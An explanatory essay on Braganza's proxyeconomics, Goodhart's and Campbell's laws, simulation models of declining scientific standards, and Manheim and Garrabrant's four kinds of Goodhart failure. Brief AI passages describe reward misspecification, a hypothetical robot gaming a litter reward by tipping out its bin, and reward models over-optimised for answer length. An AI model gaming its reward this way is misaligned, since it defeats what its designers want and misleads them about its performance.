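# Oliver Braganza's proxyeconomics, Goodhart's law and reward misspecification in AI

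## What is proxyeconomics, and what do Goodhart's and Campbell's laws say?

Proxyeconomics is a theory of competitions decided by imperfect measures. Its author, Oliver Braganza, is a neuroscientist at the University of Bonn who also studies economics and science itself. He asks what happens to a measure, and to the work it measures, once careers or incomes depend on scoring well. Social scientists have asked this for decades, and two of their answers are known as Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. AI researchers face a similar problem when they train a system on a numerical reward.

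Braganza started with the case of academic science. A university with two hundred applicants for one post cannot read everything they have written, let alone find out which of their results will hold up in ten years. But it can count their publications and look up each journal's impact factor, which reflects how often other papers cite the journal's articles. The applicants know this, and some will have learned to work in ways that produce many papers quickly.

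Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, introduced terms for such cases. The goal is what society wants from the competition, here true and relevant research. The proxy is whatever measure actually decides who wins, here the publication record. It can combine several measures, and even expert judgement, as long as they produce a ranking. A practice is a way of working that people learn at least partly from one another, such as a laboratory's habits about how much data to collect. Practices play the role that genes play in biological evolution, because a successful academic trains students who carry her habits into their own laboratories. The proxy therefore affects which habits spread as well as who gets the job.

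Other competitions also have a goal and proxies for it. Hospitals exist to improve patients' health and compete on patient numbers and profit. Schools exist to teach, and authorities judge them by test scores. For markets, Braganza takes the goal to be people's well-being and the proxies to be income, profit and GDP.

A sceptic will ask who gets to say what a market is for. Braganza grants that such goals are very hard to define and that one might see them as mere public justification. He assumes a goal anyway, because a measure can only go wrong relative to a goal, so one cannot state Goodhart's law without it. That seems right, but then a charge that an institution has become corrupt is only as strong as the case for the goal it is judged against, and that case is much easier to make for science than for markets.

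### The two laws

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, formulated his law in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Central bankers had found fairly stable statistical relations between the quantity of money and other economic variables, and they hoped to steer the economy by adjusting the money supply. Goodhart observed that such relations tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. The relations depended on how banks and borrowers acted, and they acted differently under the new policy.

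The wording of Goodhart's law that nearly everyone quotes comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version covers any measure and is blunter than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency.

Donald T. Campbell, a social scientist who studied the effects of high-stakes testing in schools, claimed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures that corrupt the indicator become. The indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

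Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's. Goodhart described a regularity that breaks down when policymakers use it for control, so they lose an instrument. Campbell also claimed that the thing being measured gets worse. A story Braganza told in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) illustrates the difference. The French colonial government of Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying citizens for every rat tail they delivered. Soon people saw rats without tails running around, presumably left alive to breed. A tail no longer stood for a dead rat, which illustrates Goodhart's law. Some residents then set up rat farms, so the scheme was producing the rats it was meant to eliminate, as Campbell's law would predict.

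Braganza mostly cites the two laws together to support a single claim. For many purposes this does no harm, but the laws need different evidence. For example, evidence that publication counts have stopped tracking research quality does not establish that the quality has fallen.

Who first described the problem is disputed. Goodhart and Campbell wrote at about the same time, and Braganza suspects that Goodhart owes his fame as the law's originator to Strathern's phrase. Braganza also points to Steven Kerr's classic management paper from the same period, on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", and to the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote about the unanticipated consequences of purposive action in 1936. Even then, Merton thought that practically every major social thinker had touched on the problem.

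### Why every proxy becomes a target

Braganza claims that in a competitive social system any proxy becomes a target for the competitors. In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, a revised version of a preprint he first posted in 2018, Braganza (2019) argued roughly as follows. A competition has to rank people, which requires a single scale. Abstract goals such as relevant research do not come with one, so somebody has to construct a proxy. Prizes go to those who do well on the proxy, so people who want the prizes will aim at it. If this is correct, Goodhart's law applies to all competitions of this type, including well-designed ones.

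Campbell's law already covered any social indicator that people use for decisions, so the observation Braganza presents as new is less novel than it may sound. He adds the premise that a competitive system cannot do without such an indicator.

Braganza gives practical reasons why even a careful institution cannot build a proxy that fully captures its goal. Competitions have to produce results within a limited time, so the proxy leaves out anything that matters to the goal but becomes visible only years later. For example, when a journal accepts a paper, no one yet knows whether the finding will replicate, so the publication record that a hiring committee relies on cannot include that information. Resources are also limited, since a test can include only so many questions and a journal can ask only so many reviewers.

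Braganza argues that we can predict these gaps by looking at how a proxy comes about, which makes the theory more useful than a general warning. For example, companies that report earnings every quarter will neglect what pays off after the quarter ends. Journals prefer positive findings to negative ones, and this publication bias distorts both the literature and individual scientists' records in a known direction.

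Competition also makes the proxy less informative. Some of this loss comes from deliberate gaming, but it can also happen without intent. In a simulation by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, sloppy research methods spread even though no simulated scientist changed methods in response to incentives.

Braganza says explicitly that he is not arguing for abandoning proxies. He studies their dangers because people often cannot avoid using them, and he does not think that a proxy under pressure must become useless. In the University of Bonn interview, he recommended combining several proxies that measure different aspects of a goal, but warned that each addition takes time and money. His father, who worked in a hospital, saw the administrative staff grow relative to the medical staff year after year. Following the historian Jerry Muller, Braganza said that at some point it is better to measure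 less, compete less and rely more on people's own wish to do their job well. He also cites a compatible result from economists who model pay, which is that the worse a measure reflects what an employer wants, the less pay should depend on it, and that a fixed wage is best if the measure is useless.

### How the work developed

Braganza, born in 1984, studied human biology and molecular biomedicine. He wrote his dissertation at Bonn's Institute for Experimental Epileptology and Cognition Research and stayed on to study neural circuits. His interest in proxies grew out of worries about the academic system. The University of Bonn's *Oliver Braganza* page now lists proxy-based optimization in complex systems among his research topics, including artificial intelligence as one example. The university's *Principal Investigators* page names him as a member of its Center for Economics and Neuroscience.

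The main theoretical paper, which centres on a simulation model, appeared in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2022. Its title no longer included the words "inevitable corruption", but this was a smaller change in position than it seems. In the preprint, Braganza had already concluded that some corruption is inevitable but that systems settle at an intermediate level, which depends on how much the proxy captures and how much people care about the goal for its own sake.

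In *Market paternalism*, a working paper from the same year, Braganza argued that unregulated markets steadily nudge people towards consuming more, for instance through advertising, and that this happens partly through cultural evolution, without anyone planning it. Economists commonly treat higher consumption as a sign of higher welfare, so consumption is a proxy here too. Braganza also links these nudges to obesity, mass surveillance and the climate crisis, which is a lot to attribute to one mechanism.

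Braganza then wrote *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024) with Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and Dakota McCoy. The paper extends the idea beyond human society to brains, animals and machines under the name "proxy failure".

### Sample sizes as a test case

The theory's one worked empirical case, from 2020, concerns why scientists keep running studies with too few subjects. Such studies have low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect. Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy, because a larger share of them are flukes. Methodologists have complained about low power since at least 1962. In neuroscience, estimates of mean power for various subfields run from 8 to 31%, while researchers generally aim for 80%.

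Braganza (2020), in *A simple model suggesting economically rational sample-size choice drives irreproducibility*, answered that small samples pay. In his model only statistically significant positive results get into print and only print brings in grants, which is publication bias in its purest form. A scientist picks the sample size with the highest profit:

Profit = IF × [α(1 − b) + power × b] − s

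Here *s* is the number of subjects in each of the two groups the study compares, and each pair of subjects costs one unit. *IF* is the grant income from one publication, measured in the number of subject pairs it would pay for. *b* is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and α is the false positive rate, set at the usual 5%. Power rises with sample size and effect size.

The paper's illustrative values show how this works. Suppose an effect is medium-sized (half a standard deviation), each publication brings in 200 units of income, and one hypothesis in five is true. A study with 64 subjects per group has the standard 80% power. It earns 40 units on average, 32 from true effects and 8 from false positives, but it costs 64, so the scientist loses 24. A study with four subjects per group has only about 9% power. It earns about 12 units on average, mostly from false positives, but it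 costs only 4, so the scientist makes a profit of about 8.

If half of all hypotheses are true, the order reverses, and the large study now nets about 21 units and the tiny one about 10. The most profitable sample size is therefore the minimum when true hypotheses are scarce. As they become more common, it rises steeply over a narrow range and then levels off, so few studies should have middling power. When Braganza drew the inputs at random from a range of plausible distributions, he consistently found two clusters of studies, one with very low power and one with high power. With what he considers realistic values of *b*, only 26 to 40% of the published positive findings were true, which limits how many of them could replicate.

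He compared five predictions with the published evidence, and with what one would expect if scientific need alone determined sample sizes.

| Prediction of the model | Expectation from scientific need | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelier hypotheses have smaller samples | Larger samples | High-impact journals, which favour novel findings, contain smaller samples |
| Larger effects have larger samples | Smaller samples | Larger reported effects go with smaller samples |
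| More grant income per publication means larger samples | No relation | No direct evidence; samples are larger where each subject costs less |
| Power clusters at low and high values | One cluster around 80% | Two clusters, none around 80% |
| Fewer than half of findings replicate | More than half | 11 and 22% in pharmaceutical studies; 36, 61 and 62% in psychology and experimental economics |

The two clusters of statistical power are the model's most impressive match with the data. They did not depend on a particular choice of inputs. A rival model by Miller and Ulrich, which starts from the scientific value of findings, yields a single broad cluster. But Braganza compared general patterns and did not fit his model to the data.

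The second prediction seems to fail. Braganza replies that the evidence is misleading because of the "winner's curse". A small study reaches significance only if it happens to overestimate the effect, so small published studies will report large effects whatever the true effect size. This is fair, but it also weakens the first match between his predictions and the evidence. Prestigious journals might prefer to publish inflated effects, and that alone could fill them with small samples. Two of the five replication rates are above one half. Braganza suggests that fields differ in how many of their hypotheses are true. Perhaps they do, but nobody knows the true values of *b*, so a prediction that depends on them is hard to refute.

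The sample-size data cannot show whether scientists work out what is profitable or whether those with expensive practices lose their funding and leave, because the model gives the same result in both cases. Braganza allows for both and thinks they may reinforce each other.

Braganza's preferred remedy keeps the competition but changes which results can be published. Under conditional equivalence testing, a scientist who finds no significant effect runs a further test of whether any effect is too small to matter. If the data show that it is, the journal publishes that result too. In the more favourable of the two versions he simulated, at least 90% of published findings were true, except where income per publication was low.

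### The same problem in AI

Braganza himself made the comparison with AI in the University of Bonn interview. He said that an AI system's objective function, the formula that scores its outputs, is by definition a proxy for what people really want from the system.

In AI, reward misspecification means that a training reward does not fully express what the designer wants. Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated reward while defeating its purpose. Suppose a designer wants a clean floor and rewards a robot for each piece of litter it drops into a bin. The robot can score very well by tipping the bin out and collecting the same litter again, much like the rat farmers of Hanoi. The reward is misspecified even if no robot ever discovers this trick.

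## How does competition on a proxy corrupt practices in Braganza's model?

Braganza's model extends an earlier simulation in which scientific standards fall even though no scientist lowers them on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish new findings only when they are positive. Each laboratory has a level of effort it puts into avoiding false positives, and more careful work takes longer. At every time step, one of the older laboratories closes and a new one replaces it, copying the methods of a laboratory that has published a lot, with small random changes.

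The model's formulas show how strongly competition on a proxy rewards carelessness. In the model, one hypothesis in ten is true. Assuming every laboratory detects 80% of true effects, a laboratory at the simulation's starting effort level has a false positive rate of 5% and publishes about 8 papers per 100 time steps, of which 36% are wrong. At the lowest effort level, the false positive rate is 67%, and the laboratory publishes about 68 papers in the same time, of which 88% are wrong. Low effort therefore spreads even if everyone is honest.

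Replication did not stop this in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the reward for a new finding, effort fell to the minimum, though more slowly. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck and had the best records of all, so new laboratories copied them.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and confirmed the decline. They also found a coding error in the simulations where laboratories' replication rates could evolve. In the corrected version, replications take over nearly all research for a while, because careless replications are easy to publish. Careless new research then brings even greater rewards and displaces them. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in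 *Correction to: 'The natural selection of bad science'*, but it does not change their conclusion.

Smaldino and McElreath called their own picture somewhat pessimistic, since they believe that most scientists want to find out the truth. But that wish has no effect in their model. Braganza set out to test whether it could have one, or whether selection would remove the people who act on it. He borrowed from economists' "multitasking" models, in which a worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and the worker may care about the others anyway.

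### One time step

Braganza draws the proxy and the goal as two axes with an angle γ between them. At γ = 0° the proxy is perfect. At 90°, work aimed purely at the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. An agent's practice is a direction in this space, which makes an angle θ with the proxy axis. Her effort *e* is how far she goes in that direction:

Proxy value = e × cos(θ)

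Goal value = e × cos(γ − θ)

Each time step begins with a decision phase. One after another, in random order, the agents look at everyone's current proxy values and adjust their effort to get the highest utility:

Utility = g × goal value + prospect − e²/t

Here *g* is how much the agent cares about the goal for its own sake, and *t* is her talent, which makes effort easier. The prospect term represents her wish to win. Braganza took it from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In the model this point is the survival threshold, the proxy value that separates winners from losers. If competition *c* is 0.9, only the top tenth of agents are above it. An agent who is *d* points above the threshold gains d^0.88, and one who is *d* points below loses 2.25 × d^0.88, so falling short hurts more than twice as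 much as an equal success pleases.

Suppose γ is 45° and two agents both have a talent of 10. One has a pure proxy practice (θ = 0°) and the other a pure goal practice (θ = 45°). At effort 10, the proxy-oriented agent produces a proxy value of 10 and a goal value of 7.07. For the goal-oriented agent, these numbers are reversed. If the survival threshold is 9, the proxy-oriented agent reaches it with effort 9, at a cost of 8.1. The goal-oriented agent needs effort 12.7, at a cost of 16.2. Her cost of staying in the profession is twice as high, although she also produces twice as much goal value.

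In the evolution phase that follows, each loser has a 10% chance of removal in the standard setting. A randomly chosen winner produces a successor to replace each removed loser. The successor inherits the winner's practice angle with a small random change (a standard deviation of 2°), but its talent is drawn anew. Competition can therefore keep talented people in the system, but talent cannot build up over generations as proxy-oriented practices can.

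### What happened in the simulations

In most of his simulations, Braganza used 100 agents, γ = 45° and practices initially spread evenly between the two axes. He ran each level of competition ten times. With no intrinsic motivation (g = 0), proxy and goal value after 100 steps both peaked at a competition level of about 0.6. Agents had little reason to exert themselves when competition was weaker, and many cut their effort when it was much stronger because they had no realistic chance of winning.

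Goal-oriented agents were especially likely to give up under strong competition, even if they were talented. Some losers contributed more to the goal than many winners did. Meanwhile, selection moved the average practice towards the proxy, and this happened faster when competition was stronger. So far this agrees with Smaldino and McElreath.

When Braganza gave the agents a moderate intrinsic incentive (g = 1) and ran the model for 10,000 steps, practices moved towards the proxy but stopped before they served only the proxy. They stopped at about the same angle however strong the competition was, and the level of competition that best served the goal was now only about 0.2.

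Braganza also changed *g*, so the fall from 0.6 to 0.2 cannot be attributed to time alone. In the 2019 preprint, runs of just 100 steps with *g* = 1 already showed no gain for the goal beyond a competition level of about 0.4, while the proxy value peaked at a level of about 0.6. An institution that judged itself by its proxy would therefore have chosen too much competition.

Braganza varied one parameter at a time and found that γ and *g* determined how corrupt the practices eventually became. The level of competition and the chance of removal mainly determined how quickly the practices reached that level.

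### Why the slide stops

Braganza's explanation is that agents whose practices come very close to the proxy know they contribute little to the goal, so caring about the goal no longer drives them to work hard. They then lose to agents whose practices serve the goal slightly better, even though those agents need more effort for each point of proxy value.

A simplified version of the model, which is not Braganza's own, shows how this works. Suppose that each point of proxy value is always worth the same amount *k* to an agent, wherever the threshold is. Her best choice of effort is then

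e = (t/2) × [g × cos(γ − θ) + k × cos(θ)]

With γ = 45°, a talent of 10, and *g* and *k* both equal to 1, different practices lead to these results:

| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure proxy) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° (pure goal) | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The agent at 11.25° wins. She works harder than the pure proxy agent because she gets more satisfaction from what she does for the goal, and her extra effort more than makes up for her less efficient practice. Selection therefore pushes practices towards 11.25° from both sides. If *g* were zero, it would push them all the way to 0°.

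An agent who could choose her own practice would prefer 22.5°, because her utility is highest there. In this simplified version, selection settles at half the angle that agents would choose, whatever the values of γ, *g* and *k*. This would explain why the final practice angle roughly doubled when Braganza let agents adjust their practices as well as their effort. The angle where selection settles also does not depend on talent or the level of competition, which matches his finding that these do not determine the final level of corruption.

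Braganza calls the final state lock-in. The agents value the goal and know how little they contribute to it, but the system stays in this state because changing practice is risky. As the table shows, an agent who moved from 11.25° to the practice she prefers would lower her proxy value from 8.9 to 8.5, which would put her at greater risk of removal.

Agents in the main version of Braganza's model cannot change their practices at all, but a trap remains even when they can. Winning depends on rank, so if everyone moved towards the goal together, the threshold for winning would fall and nobody would need to lose their place. An agent who moved alone could lose its place, because the threshold would not fall in the same way. Braganza compares proxy-based competition to a public goods dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but each person does better by not cooperating.

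### How far to trust the model

The largest gap is that nobody has measured *g* in a real profession. Braganza says that the relative strength of moral and competitive motives is unknown, particularly among working professionals, and that both may be much stronger than in laboratory experiments. It is also unclear how to measure γ in a field such as academic publishing. The model therefore predicts that corruption will stop increasing at some point if people care, but not whether the profession will end up slightly or badly corrupt.

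The halt also depends on the assumption that people who care about the goal work harder overall. In the table, the agent at 11.25° wins only because her effort is 9.1 instead of 8.5. If everyone already worked as many hours as they could, effort would be equal and the pure proxy practice would win again. This seems a serious worry for academic science, where many competitors are probably close to that limit.

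The model also simplifies the goal and the proxy. All agents in a given run share one goal and care about it equally, whereas real people differ in how much they care and often disagree about what their profession is for. The model keeps γ fixed throughout, so institutions never repair the proxy and competitors never discover new ways to game it. In the preprint, Braganza pointed out that institutions create the proxy and that past winners largely design those institutions. He thought modelling these institutions could help explain how γ arises, and he also suggested letting *g* change as moral ideas spread between agents.

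Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, used a rival model to challenge the assumption that competitors can always score better by neglecting the goal. They started from Smaldino and McElreath's model of laboratories but let effort also improve the choice of hypotheses. A laboratory that thinks harder about theory tests more hypotheses that are true, so it gets more positive results to publish. In their simulations, laboratories with minimal effort had a 1% chance of picking a true hypothesis, and this chance rose towards 25% as effort increased. High effort then survived, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the available methods allowed.

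The outcome differed because laboratories had to earn their better hypotheses. When Stewart and Plotkin gave every laboratory a 25% chance of a true hypothesis regardless of effort, standards collapsed as before. Even when laboratories must earn better hypotheses, a field can settle into either of two stable states, one with high effort and one with minimal effort, depending on where it starts. The starting point hardly matters in Braganza's model. Even when all practices were purely goal-oriented at first, they slid to the usual level as long as successors' practices could vary at all.

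For a field that currently has high standards, Braganza's model therefore predicts that pressure to publish will erode them to some degree, while Stewart and Plotkin's predicts that they will last if good theory leads to more publications. Each model may be right about different fields. One could test this by checking whether a field's more careful laboratories publish more or less than the others.

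The existing evidence does not settle whether practices evolve as they do in Braganza's model. His agents behave like participants in economists' experiments on contests. They try hardest at intermediate levels of competition, those who are far behind give up, and effort splits into a high and a low group. Braganza did not design the model to produce these patterns, which counts in its favour. But the patterns come from the model's prospect term and appear even with selection switched off, so they are not evidence that practices evolve.

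Braganza cites data that Smaldino and McElreath collected from 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24%, with no trend over time. Braganza argues that this fits a decline in practices that stopped partway better than one that continued to the bottom. It does, but we would also expect no trend if selection had little effect on power.

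Braganza tested whether his main result depends on details of the model. He replaced the prospect term with a simple step, so that agents cared only about whether they won. He also tried replacing it with a straight line while changing the rule for choosing whose practices get passed on. In the preprint, he let agents see only 9 or 22 neighbours. Intrinsic motivation still limited the corruption, and over 100 further runs with other starting values did not change which parameters mattered. The finding that an intermediate level of competition is best is less secure, because the peak disappeared with the straight line. These checks make it unlikely that the main result is a programming accident, but they don't replace the missing measurements of *g*.

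### Three remedies

Braganza's remedies correspond to γ, *c* and *g*. He considers improving the proxy the most reliable. An institution can find and repair a specific weakness, or penalise a specific corrupt practice. For example, some journals now accept registered reports, committing to publish a study before anyone knows its results. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites evidence that such papers report negative results far more often than the general literature. However, Braganza thinks complex social systems offer so many ways to game a measure that γ may often be closer to 90° than to 0°.

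Institutions can also reduce competition. In the model, this makes agents happier and slows the corruption of practices, which gives an institution more time to improve its proxy, but practices still end up in the same state. For cases where a better proxy would cost too much, Braganza mentions partial lotteries, which leave some of the decision to chance.

The remaining option is to strengthen intrinsic motivation. Braganza thinks this depends on valuing the goal and knowing how one's own work affects it, so he recommends education, including in the humanities. The simplified calculation suggests that motivation alone can achieve only so much, because even if agents cared only about the goal, selection would hold their practices at half of γ, or 22.5° in the example. If they could also choose their practices, they would reach 45°. Motivation therefore helps much more when people are free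 to depart from inherited habits, and in the preprint Braganza suggested that training in good research practices could give scientists some of that freedom.

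## Which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart failure does selection produce?

How an institution should repair a failing proxy depends on why it fails. If a hiring committee's favourites were merely lucky, it can discount their records, but this does little against candidates who have learned to game the publication count. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and David Manheim helped him turn the list into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They call whoever does the optimising the regulator. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts everything that scores above some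 threshold on the proxy, much as Braganza's model separates winners from losers.

### The four kinds

Regressional failure occurs because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Abram Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model of it is

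Proxy score = goal value + noise

Suppose goal value and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A candidate's expected goal value is then her score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance, which is one half. A candidate who scores 3 therefore has an expected goal value of 1.5 and expected noise of 1.5.

The proxy overstates the goal by a factor of two, but selection still helps, because candidates who score 3 have a higher goal value on average than those who score 2. If the committee takes the top tenth of applicants, the winners average about 2.5 on the proxy and 1.2 on the goal, compared with 0 for all applicants. However, the score becomes a poor guide to differences among the winners, since its correlation with goal value is 0.71 among all applicants but only 0.38 among the top tenth.

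Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable because no measure is exact. Demski and Garrabrant say it seems the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", which in this example means halving the scores. Both claims can be true, because halving the scores corrects the committee's expectations, but the committee still can't tell which winners were lucky.

The halving rule also depends on the normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between proxy and goal occur. If the distribution of these discrepancies has a long tail, pushing the proxy ever higher can stop helping the goal (their "weak Goodhart's law") or harm it (their "strong Goodhart's law").

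Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches extreme proxy values, where the relationship that held under ordinary conditions no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so that readings at the top of its scale go with more damage than one would expect from the lower readings. The same thing can happen with a perfect instrument if the regulator has fitted too simple a formula, such as a straight line to a curve.

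Causal failure requires the regulator to act on the world, and the action itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, pupils' scores on two tests may correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher trains this skill in everyone, pupils differ less in it, and a score on one test predicts the score on the other less well. This can happen even if the teacher hasn't misunderstood anything.

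In adversarial failure, another agent with different goals causes the collapse. Sometimes the regulator's incentive prompts this, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. In other cases, the agent exploits a choice that the regulator was going to make anyway. Suppose a ministry plans to name as models the schools with the best test scores. A textbook publisher that knows this can supply its books mainly to schools whose scores overstate what their pupils have learned. Many of the model schools will then use its books, whether or not the books are good.

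Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law under this last form of adversarial failure because agents try to corrupt the measure once they know which one the regulator will use.

### One mechanism for all four?

When Garrabrant announced the paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), he wrote that Goodhart's law "is not a single phenomenon". John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue nearly the opposite in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, that examples from economics, biology, neuroscience and AI share one mechanism, proxy failure. In each case a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. The regulator can be a government, a market or the peahens who choose among peacocks. The agents need not be conscious or even active, as long as they can produce the proxy in several ways.

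According to John and colleagues, two conditions create pressure towards failure. First, the agents' scores on the proxy must affect outcomes such as their pay or survival. Second, many causal routes must lead to the proxy partly independently of the goal, or to the goal partly independently of the proxy. Some route to the proxy will then probably take fewer resources than the routes that also serve the goal. They expect this to become more likely as systems become more complex, but acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

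One of their biological examples shows how the mechanism works without intentions. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns race for one. Speed is the mother's proxy for quality. A weak newborn whose growth has gone into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly, so selection favours strong forearms without any newborn planning it.

John and colleagues argue that the divergence between proxy and goal stays limited when the regulator is itself under selection. If a company rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make, it may get many short calls and few sales. If this goes far enough, the company will go bankrupt, so its managers have a strong reason to step in. Similarly, natural selection limits ornaments that attract mates, because a bird with too cumbersome a tail does not survive. Some human institutions face few such constraints,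 and they expect proxy failure there to be persistent and far-reaching. Universities seem to be an example, since they rarely close because their findings fail to replicate.

These constraints make the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because one can always say that the pressure was strong enough if a proxy diverges from its goal, and that something held it back if not. John and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a formal model of their mechanism would look like. Without one, it is hard to predict whether a proxy will diverge.

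The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term "proxy failure" more narrowly, for cases where maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. One of his examples shows that divergence between a proxy and true value need not be harmful. In the example, true value is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources force a trade-off between them. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of it and no beauty. This is a loss if she started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if she started with 2.

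In an appendix, John and colleagues treat regressional and extremal failure as problems of inference, in which searching for high proxy values leads to a region where the proxy is a worse guide but doesn't change the world. They treat causal and adversarial failure as problems of control, in which someone's action changes the proxy or the goal. They suggest that extremal failure is arguably a generalised form of regressional failure and that adversarial failure seems to be a special case of causal failure. Once a regulator acts on a faulty inference, they argue, that failure becomes causal too, so all four kinds fit their mechanism.

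A common description may well fit all four kinds, but a regulator most needs to know which kind is occurring. Halving the scores is sensible if luck has inflated them, but it works poorly against people who will look for a way around the next rule.

### Where selection fits

Neither paper places Braganza's simulation among the four kinds, so the classification that follows is an interpretation.

A single round of selection in Braganza's model produces regressional failure. An agent's proxy value depends only on her effort and practice, with no random error, but differences between agents' practices take the place of the noise in Manheim and Garrabrant's formula. Selecting for high proxy values also selects for practices that serve the proxy at the expense of the goal. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation also includes luck, since some careless laboratories escape detection.

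Inheritance with small random changes can also lead a population to adopt practices that nobody used when the proxy was introduced, which makes extremal failure possible. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory at the starting effort level publishes 8 papers, of which about 5 are correct. At that rate, a laboratory that published 68 papers would get more than 40 right, but one that reaches 68 by working at the lowest effort level gets only about 8 right. Braganza's model cannot produce extremal failure of this type, because the angle between proxy and goal is the same for every practice and never changes.

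Whether selection can produce causal failure depends on how the term is defined. Manheim and Garrabrant require an intervention. If a regulator merely selects and overlooks a route to the proxy that bypasses the goal, they classify the result as regressional or extremal. John and colleagues come close to calling every such route causal. Their appendix counts it as causal failure when a regulator selects passive agents because those agents cause the proxy to increase.

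Other researchers use "causal failure" more loosely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example that involves only selection. Suppose that longer answers from a language model tend to be better, but only because informative answers are usually long. Selecting by a score that rewards length then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper classifies this as causal failure, although the researchers expected it to look much like regressional failure in their experiments. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, a university would produce causal failure if it split its scientists' results into more papers itself, but not if it only hired by publication count.

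Adversarial failure arises when agents choose their practices deliberately. Manheim and Garrabrant model incentives by adding the regulator's metric to what the agent already wanted. Braganza's utility function has almost the same form, with one term for the goal, one for winning and a deduction for effort. His agents can therefore be adversarial in the technical sense even though they don't intend to harm the regulator. In his simulations, adversarial failure was milder than the failure from selection alone. Practices ended up closer to the goal when agents could choose them, because the agents valued the goal, while selection did not reward practices for serving it.

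### Is inheritance a fifth kind?

In a footnote, Manheim and Garrabrant describe evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure in which each generation arises from the states selected in the previous one. They leave it aside as unnecessary for explaining the basic dynamics. This seems right, since inheritance adds no new way for a proxy and a goal to diverge, but inheritance does determine which discrepancies last.

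Suppose the earlier candidate, with a score of 3 and an expected goal value of 1.5, has students who inherit everything except her luck. If the discrepancy of 1.5 is luck, the students will have the same goal value but score only 1.5 on average, so the next generation keeps the benefit to the goal without the error. If the discrepancy comes from a practice that inflates scores, the students inherit the practice and also score 3, and the next round of selection can favour those who have taken it further.

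Even then, the goal suffers only if the practice takes something away from it. In Braganza's model it does, because an agent who turns from the goal towards the proxy produces less goal value for the same effort. So inheritance is better understood as a process that repeats and accumulates some of the four kinds of failure than as a fifth kind.

Inheritance also changes the failure from one of inference to one of control, a distinction drawn by John and colleagues. In one round of hiring, the committee picks from a given pool of applicants. Once the people it hires train the next applicants, its choices have changed the pool. This can happen without anyone intending it, which suggests that Manheim and Garrabrant's account of Campbell's law is too narrow. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, the use of publication counts makes the research itself worse, as Campbell's law predicts, but no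 laboratory tries to corrupt anything.

### Objections to a single phenomenon

The journal printed 20 commentaries with John and colleagues' paper, and some questioned how widely the concept applies. Ullman and Bridgers described agents who understand a request but deliberately act as if they didn't. A child told to put the tablet down, for example, may lay it on the table and carry on watching. The parent's goal was easy to convey, so a better measure would not help. John and colleagues agreed that appealing to common ground can help in such cases, but they were unsure whether to count spoken requests as proxies. They prefer to define a proxy as a quantity on a single scale, because this connects their theory to the mathematics of optimisation. That choice is reasonable, but it excludes some of what people call gaming the rules.

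The psychologist Bruce Burns compared proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Such a rule can mislead, but it does not seem to get worse with use. Burns suggested that this is because a person's memory and decision-making have no conflicting goals, whereas the residents of Hanoi wanted an income and the officials wanted fewer rats. Proxy failure may then be solved by aligning goals rather than improving the proxy.

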